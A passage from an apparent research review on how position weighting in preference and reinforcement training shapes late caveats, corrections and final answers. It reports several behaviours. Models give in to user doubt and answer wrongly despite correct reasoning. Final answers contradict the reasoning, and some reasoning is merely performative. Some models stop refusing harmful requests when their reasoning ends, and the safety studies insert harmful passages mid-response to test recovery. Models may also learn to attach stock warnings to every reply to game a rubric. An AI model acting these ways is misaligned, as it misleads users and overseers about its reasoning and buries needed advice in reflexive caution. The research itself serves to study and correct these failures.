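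So late text in the training data improved what the students wrote earlier. The researchers suggest that reflections show a model several ways to solve the same problem. A position weight that nearly ignored everything after the first answer would lose most of this benefit, even though that text contains few corrections. The result is hard to reconcile with the success of training on openings alone, but Ji and colleagues trained a model on its own solutions, whereas these students learned from stronger models and had more to gain from extra text.

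Training on more examples of corrections did not teach the student models to correct themselves. Kang and colleagues built five training sets, in which the share of solutions containing a successful correction ranged from 0% to 100%. After a wrong answer, a student's next answer was right between 3.6% and 5.9% of the time, with no upward trend as the share increased. Plain imitation doesn't reduce the weight of late tokens, so low weight on those tokens can't be the only reason models rarely learn to correct themselves. Reinforcement learning had a similar result in a 7-billion-parameter model, where it raised the accuracy of first answers by 7.7 points but the contribution of reflections by only 0.1 points.

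Some late reasoning may have no effect on the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) identified steps that models wrote after they had apparently settled on an answer internally. Replacing the text of these steps left accuracy essentially unchanged, while replacing neighboring or random steps lowered it more.

*Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) describes late text that does change the outcome. Models reasoned about images before they answered, and sometimes the final answer overturned the one in the reasoning, typically because the model started the task again and answered from the image. Only 34% of the reasoning passages stated an explicit answer, so the counts of these reversals are lower bounds. These corrections come after the reasoning has formally ended, later than the reflections that Kang and colleagues studied.

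Yeo and colleagues counted uses of "alternatively" and found that the count rose when they lowered the discount factor. This is the nearest evidence on how position weights affect corrections, but the word marks a change of approach whether or not the earlier one was wrong, so the count doesn't show whether discounting makes corrections more or less common.

### Final answers

A reasoning model usually writes its final answer after a fixed marker that closes the reasoning. There is some evidence on how position weights affect these answers. D2PO's strong decay hurt mathematics scores no more than DPO did, while a low discount factor made a model worse at long problems. When Ayoub and colleagues discounted the whole response, answers were sometimes too short. These results concern whether the answer is right. A final answer can also depart from the reasoning before it, but the studies of this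 failure did not vary position weights.

Under ordinary conditions, a model's final answer reliably matches the answer its reasoning reached. When Kang and colleagues cut solutions off at an intermediate answer and had the model write its final answer, the two differed in fewer than 0.5% of cases.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from a model's internal state whether it would refuse a request. They then applied the probe at every token while reasoning models worked through harmful requests. In models with weak safety training, the predicted probability of refusal rose during the reasoning, leveled off, and dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which form the marker that closes the reasoning. Models that were better at refusing, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

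Yin and colleagues trained the probe on refusals of harmful requests and on normal responses to ordinary conversations, so it may have learned to recognize harmful topics rather than an intention to refuse. If so, the high level during the reasoning would show only that the model had detected harmful content. The researchers' interventions are stronger evidence that something goes wrong near the end. Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small set of attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Switching off about 3% of the heads reduced the share of harmful responses to below 10%.

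A little training also repaired much of the damage. From a safety dataset of about 40,000 examples, the researchers selected the 700 with the largest drop. Training on these reduced harmful responses on one test from 32.0% to 5.0% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 31.2% to 3.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Training on the full dataset reduced them slightly further, to 2.5% and 1.0%.

This kind of failure can occur without low weights on late tokens. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models were trained by plain imitation, which weights every token equally. They are distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek made them by having smaller models imitate about 800,000 of R1's responses, without any reinforcement learning (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025, *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*).

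The decision may come much earlier than the drop. Yamaguchi and colleagues restarted reasoning from successive sentences, using requests where different lines of reasoning led to different outcomes. In a distilled Llama model, the first few sentences largely determined whether it would refuse. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome developed more gradually. An early decision is compatible with the later drop if the distilled model detects the harm throughout but has been heading toward an answer since its opening sentences. The drop would then mark the point where the probe can detect that course, rather than a late change in the decision.

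Under pressure from a user, a model can reason its way to the correct answer and still give a wrong one. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, asked models a question and then challenged the answer eight times with expressions of doubt, appeals to experts or wrong suggestions, but no new evidence. They looked at the first challenge after which a correct answer turned wrong. With Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode on, its reasoning still reached the correct answer in 50.7% of these cases on general-knowledge questions and 50.0% on a harder set. With the mode off, the text before the answer was still correct in only 12.8% and 14.6% of cases. For grade-school mathematics with reasoning on, the figure was 32%, from only 25 cases. The researchers expected fewer mismatches there because the answer is the last step of the calculation.

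Li and colleagues conclude that separate reasoning creates the gap, but reasoning also made the model much less likely to give in. On the general-knowledge questions, 12.0% of its answers turned wrong with reasoning and 30.1% without. Mismatches made up 50.7% of these failures with reasoning and 12.8% without, so they occurred on about 6% and 4% of questions, respectively. Reasoning therefore made mismatches somewhat more common, but their share of failures rose mainly because reasoning prevented so many of the other failures.

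The researchers also measured the probability of each answer immediately after the model's reasoning. In 84% of the mismatched cases, the correct letter was the most likely next token, and its average probability across all these cases was 0.82. They infer that something later overrides the correct answer. But if the model samples its answers from these probabilities, some mismatches could be due to chance, since a letter with a probability of 0.82 would not be chosen 18% of the time. Rewriting answers to match the reasoning did not solve the problem. Of the general-knowledge answers changed this way, 56% went from right to wrong and 13% from wrong to right, because the reasoning often also mentioned the user's wrong suggestion.

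*CORA* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tracked mismatches between reasoning and final answer in four vision-language models trained with GRPO, with rewards only for a correct final answer and the right format. GPT-5 compared the reasoning with the answer in about 719,000 responses from early, middle and late training. Mismatches persisted and often became more common. After training, the strongest model's mismatch rate ranged from 8% on a visual perception test to 16% on picture puzzles. The smallest model's rate reached 100% on the puzzles, partly because the count includes responses whose reasoning never arrives at an answer.

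When the reasoning and the final answer disagreed, the answer was right more often, which is the opposite of what we would expect if this training had neglected late tokens. The reward depends directly on the answer, so by Young's formula the answer tokens can have a large average gradient. The reasoning tokens can have one only to the extent that they change the answer. Cao and colleagues then added a reward for agreement between the reasoning and the answer. This reduced the strongest model's mismatches on the puzzles from 16.3% to 3.4%, with almost the same accuracy. But for the smallest model, mismatches on one mathematics test rose from 47.0% to 54.8%, and accuracy fell.

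### A direct test of position weights

To find out whether position weights damage endings, researchers could train copies of one model on the same preference pairs and change only the weights. For DPO, a suitable weight for token $t$ is

$$w_t = c\,\gamma^t$$

with the constant $c$ chosen for each pair so that the weights average 1 over its two responses. This keeps decay from also acting like a smaller β, as it did in D2PO. The table shows three settings for a pair of 400-token responses, one of which is the ankle answer.

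| γ | First token's weight | Last token's weight | Caveat's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 (decaying) | 2.3 | 0.31 | 2.5% |
| 1 (equal) | 1 | 1 | 7.5% |
| 1.005 (rising) | 0.31 | 2.3 | 16.1% |

A fourth copy could use the decaying weights in a random order, the same for both responses, to show whether uneven weights matter regardless of position. The researchers should also adjust β until all copies have the same KL divergence from the reference model. Choosing pairs whose two responses are similar in length would keep the rising weights from simply rewarding long responses. Each setting needs several training runs, because single runs can differ by chance.

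To teach a model about endings, the training data should include some pairs whose two responses are identical until near the end, so that only the ending can explain the label. *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a way to make such pairs for image descriptions. The method removes the last two sentences of a good description and has the model continue from there. The new version, which tends to contain more errors, becomes the rejected response. Without a further hint, the model often ended the description quickly, so anyone using this method should check that the rejected endings have real content.

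A second version of the data should move the same caveats to the beginning of the response. If position is the cause, decaying weights should make late caveats rarer and early ones more common than equal weights do, and rising weights should do the reverse. If decaying weights make caveats rarer in both places, something other than position is the cause.

The test prompts should also come in pairs, such as one user with a sprained ankle who mentions taking blood thinners and another who mentions taking no medicines. A model that warns everyone would score well on including caveats but badly on leaving out unnecessary ones. Graders should mark separately whether a caveat is present, whether it is correct and where it appears. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, the share of DeepSeek R1's answers with a disclaimer had almost no linear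 relationship to the share that were potentially harmful, so the presence of a caveat is a poor guide to the quality of the advice.

The other kinds of late content need their own scores:

- For conclusions, the support for each fifth of a summary, as Yang and colleagues measured it, with people checking statements that combine several passages. The drop at the end is not enough by itself, because it also shrinks when the earlier parts get worse.
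- For corrections, the chance of recovering from a mistake. All copies should continue the same partial solutions, some with an error and some without, so that a model that makes fewer mistakes doesn't face a different test. The correct ones would show how often a model spoils a right answer.
- For final answers, the four combinations in *Beg to Differ* (2025), which classifies an answer as correct or incorrect and as supported or unsupported by the reasoning. A cheap check for mismatches comes from *TrAC* (2026), which asks the model for its answer again after the finished reasoning. In its example, the reasoning arrives at x − 2 = 8 and the model answers 8, but when asked again it gives the correct answer, 10.

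Judges would still compare whole responses, but researchers should report this overall preference separately. Cutting the training responses in half barely lowered total scores on RewardBench, so a general score could easily stay high even if the ending is lost. All copies could also continue an answer from the same first 300 tokens, to separate bad endings from the effects of a different opening.

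*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that incorrect answers tend to be longer, so a method that shortens responses might seem to improve their accuracy. The graders should therefore report results for responses of similar length as well as for all responses.

The test needs about 1,100 prompts per model to distinguish a model that includes needed caveats 80% of the time from one that does so 75% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more prompts than AlpacaEval 2 contains, and few of its questions are likely to need a specific caveat. Using the same prompts for every model would reduce the number somewhat.

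A reinforcement learning version would also have to vary the reward, because Young's result implies that a larger weight can't reinforce a caveat that doesn't affect the score. Researchers could train with one reward that depends on the caveat and a second that doesn't, each under decaying, equal and rising weights. The weights should directly affect how fast the model learns the caveat only when the reward depends on it. If caveats also became rarer or more common under the second reward, the likely causes would be changes the model learned elsewhere in the response.

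## Training methods that direct credit to late content

Giving late tokens a larger weight, or removing a disadvantage they have, cannot reinforce content that does not affect the score. For example, exempting a final answer from the discount or using a separate λ for the value model adds no reward for writing a caveat. Other methods can supply such a reward, or make it easier to learn from, by adding a term to the objective, restarting responses from the middle, estimating what each token contributes, or scoring the ending itself.

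### A penalty for failing to recover

Young proposes an extra term for responses that have already turned harmful, where the model should turn back. Let $R$ be a set of recovery tokens that begin such a turn, such as those for "Sorry" or "I cannot", and let $Q$ be a distribution of harmful openings. Training then minimizes

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}(y)] \;+\; \mu\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\big(1-P_\theta(y_t\in R \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big] \;+\; D_{\text{KL}}(P_\theta \,\|\, P_{\text{base}})$$

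The first and last terms are the usual objective, which reduces harm while keeping the model close to the base model. The middle term penalizes the model, at every position, for the probability that it does not begin to recover, and μ sets the size of the penalty. The openings come from $Q$ rather than the model's own responses, so the model also learns what to do in situations it would almost never reach by itself.

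This term has its own discount factor, which weakens the charge at later positions. Beyond the harm horizon, Young derives the optimum exactly. If the base model begins a recovery with probability $p_0$ at position $t$, the best probability under the new objective is

$$P^* = \sigma\Big(\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \mu\gamma^{t-1}\Big)$$

The penalty therefore adds $\mu\gamma^{t-1}$ to the log-odds of recovery. The table shows the effect for $p_0$ = 0.1% and μ = 8, assuming the harm is settled before token 20.

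| γ | Recovery at token 20 | At token 100 | At token 371 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.999 | 72% | 58% | 20% |
| 0.99 | 43% | 1.9% | 0.12% |

At γ = 0.99, recovery at token 371 is hardly more likely than in the base model. Increasing μ helps little, because doubling it extends the same protection by only 69 tokens. Young includes the discount because, with γ = 1, the total divergence from the base model keeps growing with the length of the response, which may make the model lose some fluency or knowledge.

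The same idea could train a model to add a caveat. $Q$ would contain answers about sprained ankles that have reached token 370, and $R$ the tokens that open a warning. The penalty should apply only at that point, since a penalty at every position would teach the model to interrupt itself. If the base model writes the caveat 30% of the time, the penalty would raise that rate to 90% with μ = 3 and γ = 1, but only to 32% with γ = 0.99. In the earlier example, where only a gain of 0.02 in the score favored the caveat, the optimum was 34%.

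Young offers theory but no experiments, so nobody has measured late content under this objective. One practical weakness is that μ must be larger when the base model is less likely to recover. Another is that a model could reduce the penalty without turning back, because Young's examples of recovery tokens include "I", which also begins many ordinary sentences. Young also acknowledges that refusing in the middle of a response can be worse than finishing it and providing context, which is roughly what a caveat does.

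### Practicing the return to a refusal

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* describes a method that uses ordinary imitation to train a model to recover from harmful text. The researchers cut a refusal at a random point, add a short harmful passage, and train the model to give the refusal from there. For each example, they try 32 cut points and keep the one where the current model gives harmful text the highest average log-probability per token relative to a fresh refusal. The desired tokens are improbable there, so they produce large gradients, unlike the tokens of an uninterrupted refusal. Ordinary instruction data make up half the weight of the loss, to preserve the model's general usefulness.

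The comparison included two other kinds of training on the same safety data. One used intact refusals, and the other put the harmful passage only at the start of the response, as Qi, Panda and colleagues did. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses from Llama 2 7B Chat. Each range covers tests with harmful passages of 25 to 100 tokens.

| Training examples | Test passage at the start | Test passage at a random point |
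|---|---|---|
| Intact refusals | 75.3–84.3 | 76.6–85.8 |
| Harmful passage at the start | 3.8–20.9 | 18.4–34.3 |
| Harmful passage at a random point | 6.5–21.2 | 2.7–5.9 |

These results measure late behavior directly, unlike most in this field, because the model often has to change course well into a response. Training it to do so at the start only partly helped at later positions. In tests at random points on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, training at random points again worked much better, with at most 10.4% harmful responses, compared with up to 35.3% after training at the start. In tests at the start, however, it worked worse on Gemma, with 13.8% to 29.2% harmful responses, compared with 7.1% to 22.6%. Training at a mix of positions would probably work better for a developer who wants the model to recover anywhere in a response.

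The experiments did not cover caveats or conclusions. The equivalent for caveats would be to train the model to add the right warning to a confident answer that lacks one. The harmful passages in the test closely resemble those in training, and a refusal is fairly standard text, whereas the right caveat depends on the question.

### Restarting at the decision that mattered

Imitation requires someone to supply the right ending, but reinforcement learning can search for one by returning to an intermediate point and generating several new continuations. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) does this with solutions that a model writes in separate steps.

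Suppose a solution goes wrong at its fourth step and ends with a wrong answer. Plain GRPO would penalize the three sound steps too. SRPO instead prompts the model to identify the first incorrect step, then keeps steps 1 to 3 and generates four new continuations. If only one reaches the right answer, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the successful continuation gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. The model is trained only on the new steps, because the first three are masked (given a weight of zero).

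The mask matters less than it may seem because advantages within a group add up to zero. If each response had the same weight per token, the updates to an opening that all four responses share would cancel without it. GRPO divides each response's loss by its length, so the updates don't fully cancel when the continuations differ in length, and the mask removes what is left. The mask also excludes the opening from that length, which gives each new token more weight. If the shared opening has 600 tokens and the continuation 400, each new token counts 2.5 times as much as it would in an unmasked response. In a run on programming problems, where restarted and ordinary responses both provided a signal, the signal per token was typically 1.21 times as large in the restarted ones.

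Choosing the right place to restart matters more. Samanta and colleagues analyze an idealized version in which a perfect guide identifies the points where a clearly better choice exists. If a tenth of the points are like this, restarting only there needs a hundredth as many samples as restarting at random. With the constants in their theorem, the guaranteed improvement per update is also five times as large. The theorem covers a single update and leaves out the smaller amount of work needed to find the points.

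The SRPO experiments used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, both trained on 400 olympiad mathematics problems. SRPO did best on seven of ten benchmarks with Qwen and on six of ten with OLMo. Even though Qwen was trained on olympiad problems, its score on them fell slightly, from 26.0% to 25.5%, while its score on commonsense questions rose from 65.8% to 80.6%. Some of the gain may come from something other than better reasoning, such as a more reliable answer format.

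On programming problems, SRPO reached the same pass rates two to three times as fast as GRPO. A version that restarted at random steps was only about as fast as GRPO, so restarting and masking did not help without a good choice of step. The model chose a good step about half the time, according to Claude Opus 4.5. At least one of four continuations succeeded in 28.7% of cases when the model restarted at or before the real mistake, compared with 16.3% when it restarted too late.

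Training took about 1.5 times as long as GRPO, although it processed only 8% more tokens, because the restarts have to wait for a failed attempt and a diagnosis. In 65% to 88% of the restarted groups, all four continuations had the same result, usually failure, so those restarts were wasted because there was nothing to compare. Samanta and colleagues got the best results on most benchmarks by splitting eight responses evenly between fresh attempts and restarts. Using all eight for restarts did worse, perhaps because the model then isn't trained on openings.

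*R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the model diagnose its own attempt, using feedback such as error messages, and identify the turn where the trouble began. The model then tries again from that turn with the diagnosis in its context. The training text omits the diagnosis so that the model learns to act correctly without it. Training also masks the opening that the attempts share, and it triples the advantage of above-average attempts because failures otherwise dominate on hard tasks.

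R3L came first or tied for first in 26 of 27 comparisons on household, shopping, science and mathematics tasks. The researchers then removed its parts one at a time. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 72.1 |
| Without the mask | 70.6 |
| Without tripled advantages | 68.5 |
| Without diagnosis and retry (which also removes the mask) | 56.2 |
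| Plain GRPO | 47.4 |

The mask had the smallest effect here and on nearly all the other benchmarks. Most of the benefit came from finding successful continuations to learn from, not from withholding credit from the opening. R3L's restarts also reduced the number of generated turns by 28% to 34% on tasks with many turns. Despite the extra diagnosis, generation took less time than with GRPO in the four settings that Shi and colleagues timed. Small models needed a warm-up period before their diagnoses became useful.

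Both papers report overall success and do not grade endings separately. SRPO's restarts also cluster in the early middle of a solution, so it trains most of the response. Neither method would normally restart the ankle answer at token 370, because both depend on finding an error, and a missing caveat counts as one only if the scorer treats it that way.

A developer who chose that point deliberately could use far fewer responses. In the earlier two-choice example, noise from the opening meant that it took about 900 responses for the average push on the caveat to equal its standard error. If every response in the group shares the same first 370 tokens, that noise disappears, and one response is enough if the scorer is perfectly consistent. If the scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, it takes about 120 responses, each of which needs only a short new ending.

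### Estimating what each step contributes

Restarting from many points, instead of one, gives an estimate of how much each step contributed. An earlier example of this approach is *VinePPO* (2024), which Shi and colleagues describe as estimating step-level credit from sampled continuations. The method generates several continuations from just before a step and several from just after it, then averages the final scores in each group. The difference between the two averages estimates the change in expected score that the step caused, which is $\Delta_t$ in Young's analysis. PPO's value function is meant to predict the same thing, but sampling does not depend on a second network that may be biased.

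Sampling these continuations takes a lot of computation. Nine continuations from every fortieth token of the ankle answer would add about 19,800 tokens, roughly 50 times the length of the answer. Continuations from late points take the least computation, because little of the response remains to be written. With the noisy scorer above, sampling 50 continuations from just before the caveat and 50 from just after it would make the difference of 0.02 equal to its standard error. The 50 that start before the caveat would need about 30 tokens each, or 1,500 in total.

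Another option is a process reward model, which scores each intermediate step. Samanta and colleagues point out that this requires training an additional model and getting labels from either human annotators or a separate system. Shi and colleagues say its signals are often unstable. Such a model could credit a correction or caveat when it appears, but only if its training labels mark such steps as valuable.

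### Using the reward model's gradients

Hu and colleagues estimate credit for each token without extra continuations. Their method, DATC, bases the weights on $d_t$, the effect on the reward of making a token likelier. One backward pass through a frozen reward model provides the gradients for a whole response. The weights are then

$$w_t = T\,\frac{\exp(A d_t/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(A d_j/\tau)}$$

where τ controls how uneven the weights may be. In a good response, the tokens that most raise the reward get more reinforcement. In a bad one, the tokens that most lower it get more suppression. In the main experiments, τ keeps each weight between 0.25 and 4, and the average stays at 1. The ankle caveat's share of the weight could therefore be anything from 1.9% to 30%, depending on what the reward model thinks of it.

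DATC used 5.7% to 9.1% more GPU time than GRPO. It needs a reward model that splits text into the same tokens as the model being trained. With the base version of Qwen3 14B, DATC raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 37.4% to 49.6%. With the instruction-tuned version, the win rate rose from 72.8% to 73.7%, a gain smaller than the standard deviation across DATC's three runs.

A control experiment with the base model shows that the placement of the weights matters. When Hu and colleagues shuffled each response's weights among its tokens, the win rate fell to 32.6%, below GRPO's. RED, which also assigns credit to individual tokens, did even worse, at 13.2%. It credits each token according to how the reward model's score for the unfinished response changes. A plausible explanation for its low win rate is that the reward model judges unfinished text poorly, the same weakness that Yuan and colleagues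 found in value models that start from reward models.

These are overall scores again, but in one training response that began "The Greek Empire, or more accurately, Ancient Greece", the word "accurately" received a very high weight. DATC can therefore strengthen a correction that raises the reward model's score. If a caveat barely changes that score, $d_t$ is close to zero there, and in a good response the weight will tend to go to other tokens. DATC also gives the end-of-response token a fixed weight of 1, so although it can strengthen the first word of a caveat, it can't put extra pressure on a model that stops too soon.

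### Scoring the ending itself

A rubric reward asks about the content directly. A developer writes a list of criteria for a prompt, and a judge, usually another language model, marks each one as met or not. With $c_i$ equal to 1 if the response meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, and with $a_i$ as the importance of that criterion, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_i a_i c_i}{\sum_i a_i}$$

For the ankle question, one criterion might check the dose of ibuprofen, another whether the answer warns people who take blood thinners, and a third whether it tells the reader when to see a doctor.

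Such a criterion supplies the signal that reweighting cannot. The table uses the two-choice example again to compare a criterion that raises the caveat's effect on the score from 0.02 to 0.2 with a tenfold increase in the caveat's weight that leaves the score unchanged. The last column shows how many responses are needed for the average push to equal its standard error.

| Change | Average push on the caveat | Standard deviation per response | Responses needed |
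|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0042 | 0.126 | 900 |
| Ten times the weight | 0.042 | 1.26 | 900 |
| Ten times the effect on the score | 0.042 | 0.131 | 10 |

A larger weight on late tokens multiplies the noise along with the signal, while a reward criterion for the caveat increases the signal and leaves the noise from the opening unchanged. If the original score ignored the caveat completely, even a very large weight would produce no average push toward writing it, but a criterion still would. The objective can remain plain GRPO, with one terminal reward and equal token weights. Responses that contain the caveat outscore others in their group more often, which changes the average update at the point where the response either includes the caveat or omits it.

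Cao and colleagues apply the same principle by rewarding agreement between the reasoning and the final answer, and they did measure the ending. The reward made mismatches on picture puzzles much rarer for their strongest model, but it did not help in every case.

Rubric rewards could also be combined with restarts. *Chasing the Tail* (2026) studies rubric-based reward models, and Samanta and colleagues cite it as an example of a setting without an automatic checker where their method might apply, though they leave that extension to future work. The combination looks promising for caveats because a rubric criterion would make the reward depend on the ending, and the shared opening would remove most of the unrelated variation.

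A model might meet such a criterion by putting the warning right after the dose, where a reader is more likely to see it before taking a tablet. That would be a good result, even though a test that covered only endings would count the warning as missing.

### Rote caveats, longer answers and noise

A model may learn to add a warning to every response. Suppose 30% of prompts need a warning, which adds 0.2 to the reward, and the model can't tell which prompts those are. Warning every time then raises the average reward unless the penalty for an unnecessary warning is more than about 0.086. A rubric should therefore deduct points for irrelevant warnings on some prompts. Its criteria should also name the fact that a warning must include, since a stock sentence about consulting a professional could satisfy a criterion that only requires "a caveat".

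Answers may also grow longer, because criteria that can only add points encourage the model to write more. A length penalty can limit this, but it can also remove useful endings that no criterion mentions. Hu and colleagues use a penalty that begins at 1,024 tokens, so adding 30 tokens to a 370-token answer is not penalized. This discourages caveats less than a discount on every token would, but it does little to prevent padding in short answers.

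Judges also make mistakes. If a judge misreads the warning criterion 10% of the time, in either direction, the effective difference between including and omitting the caveat falls from 0.2 to 0.16. This is tolerable at first, but it becomes more of a problem once the model nearly always includes the caveat. Judge errors may then account for most of the differences within a group, and GRPO magnifies those differences when it divides by the standard deviation. Hu and colleagues limit the problem by never dividing by less than half of a fixed reward scale.
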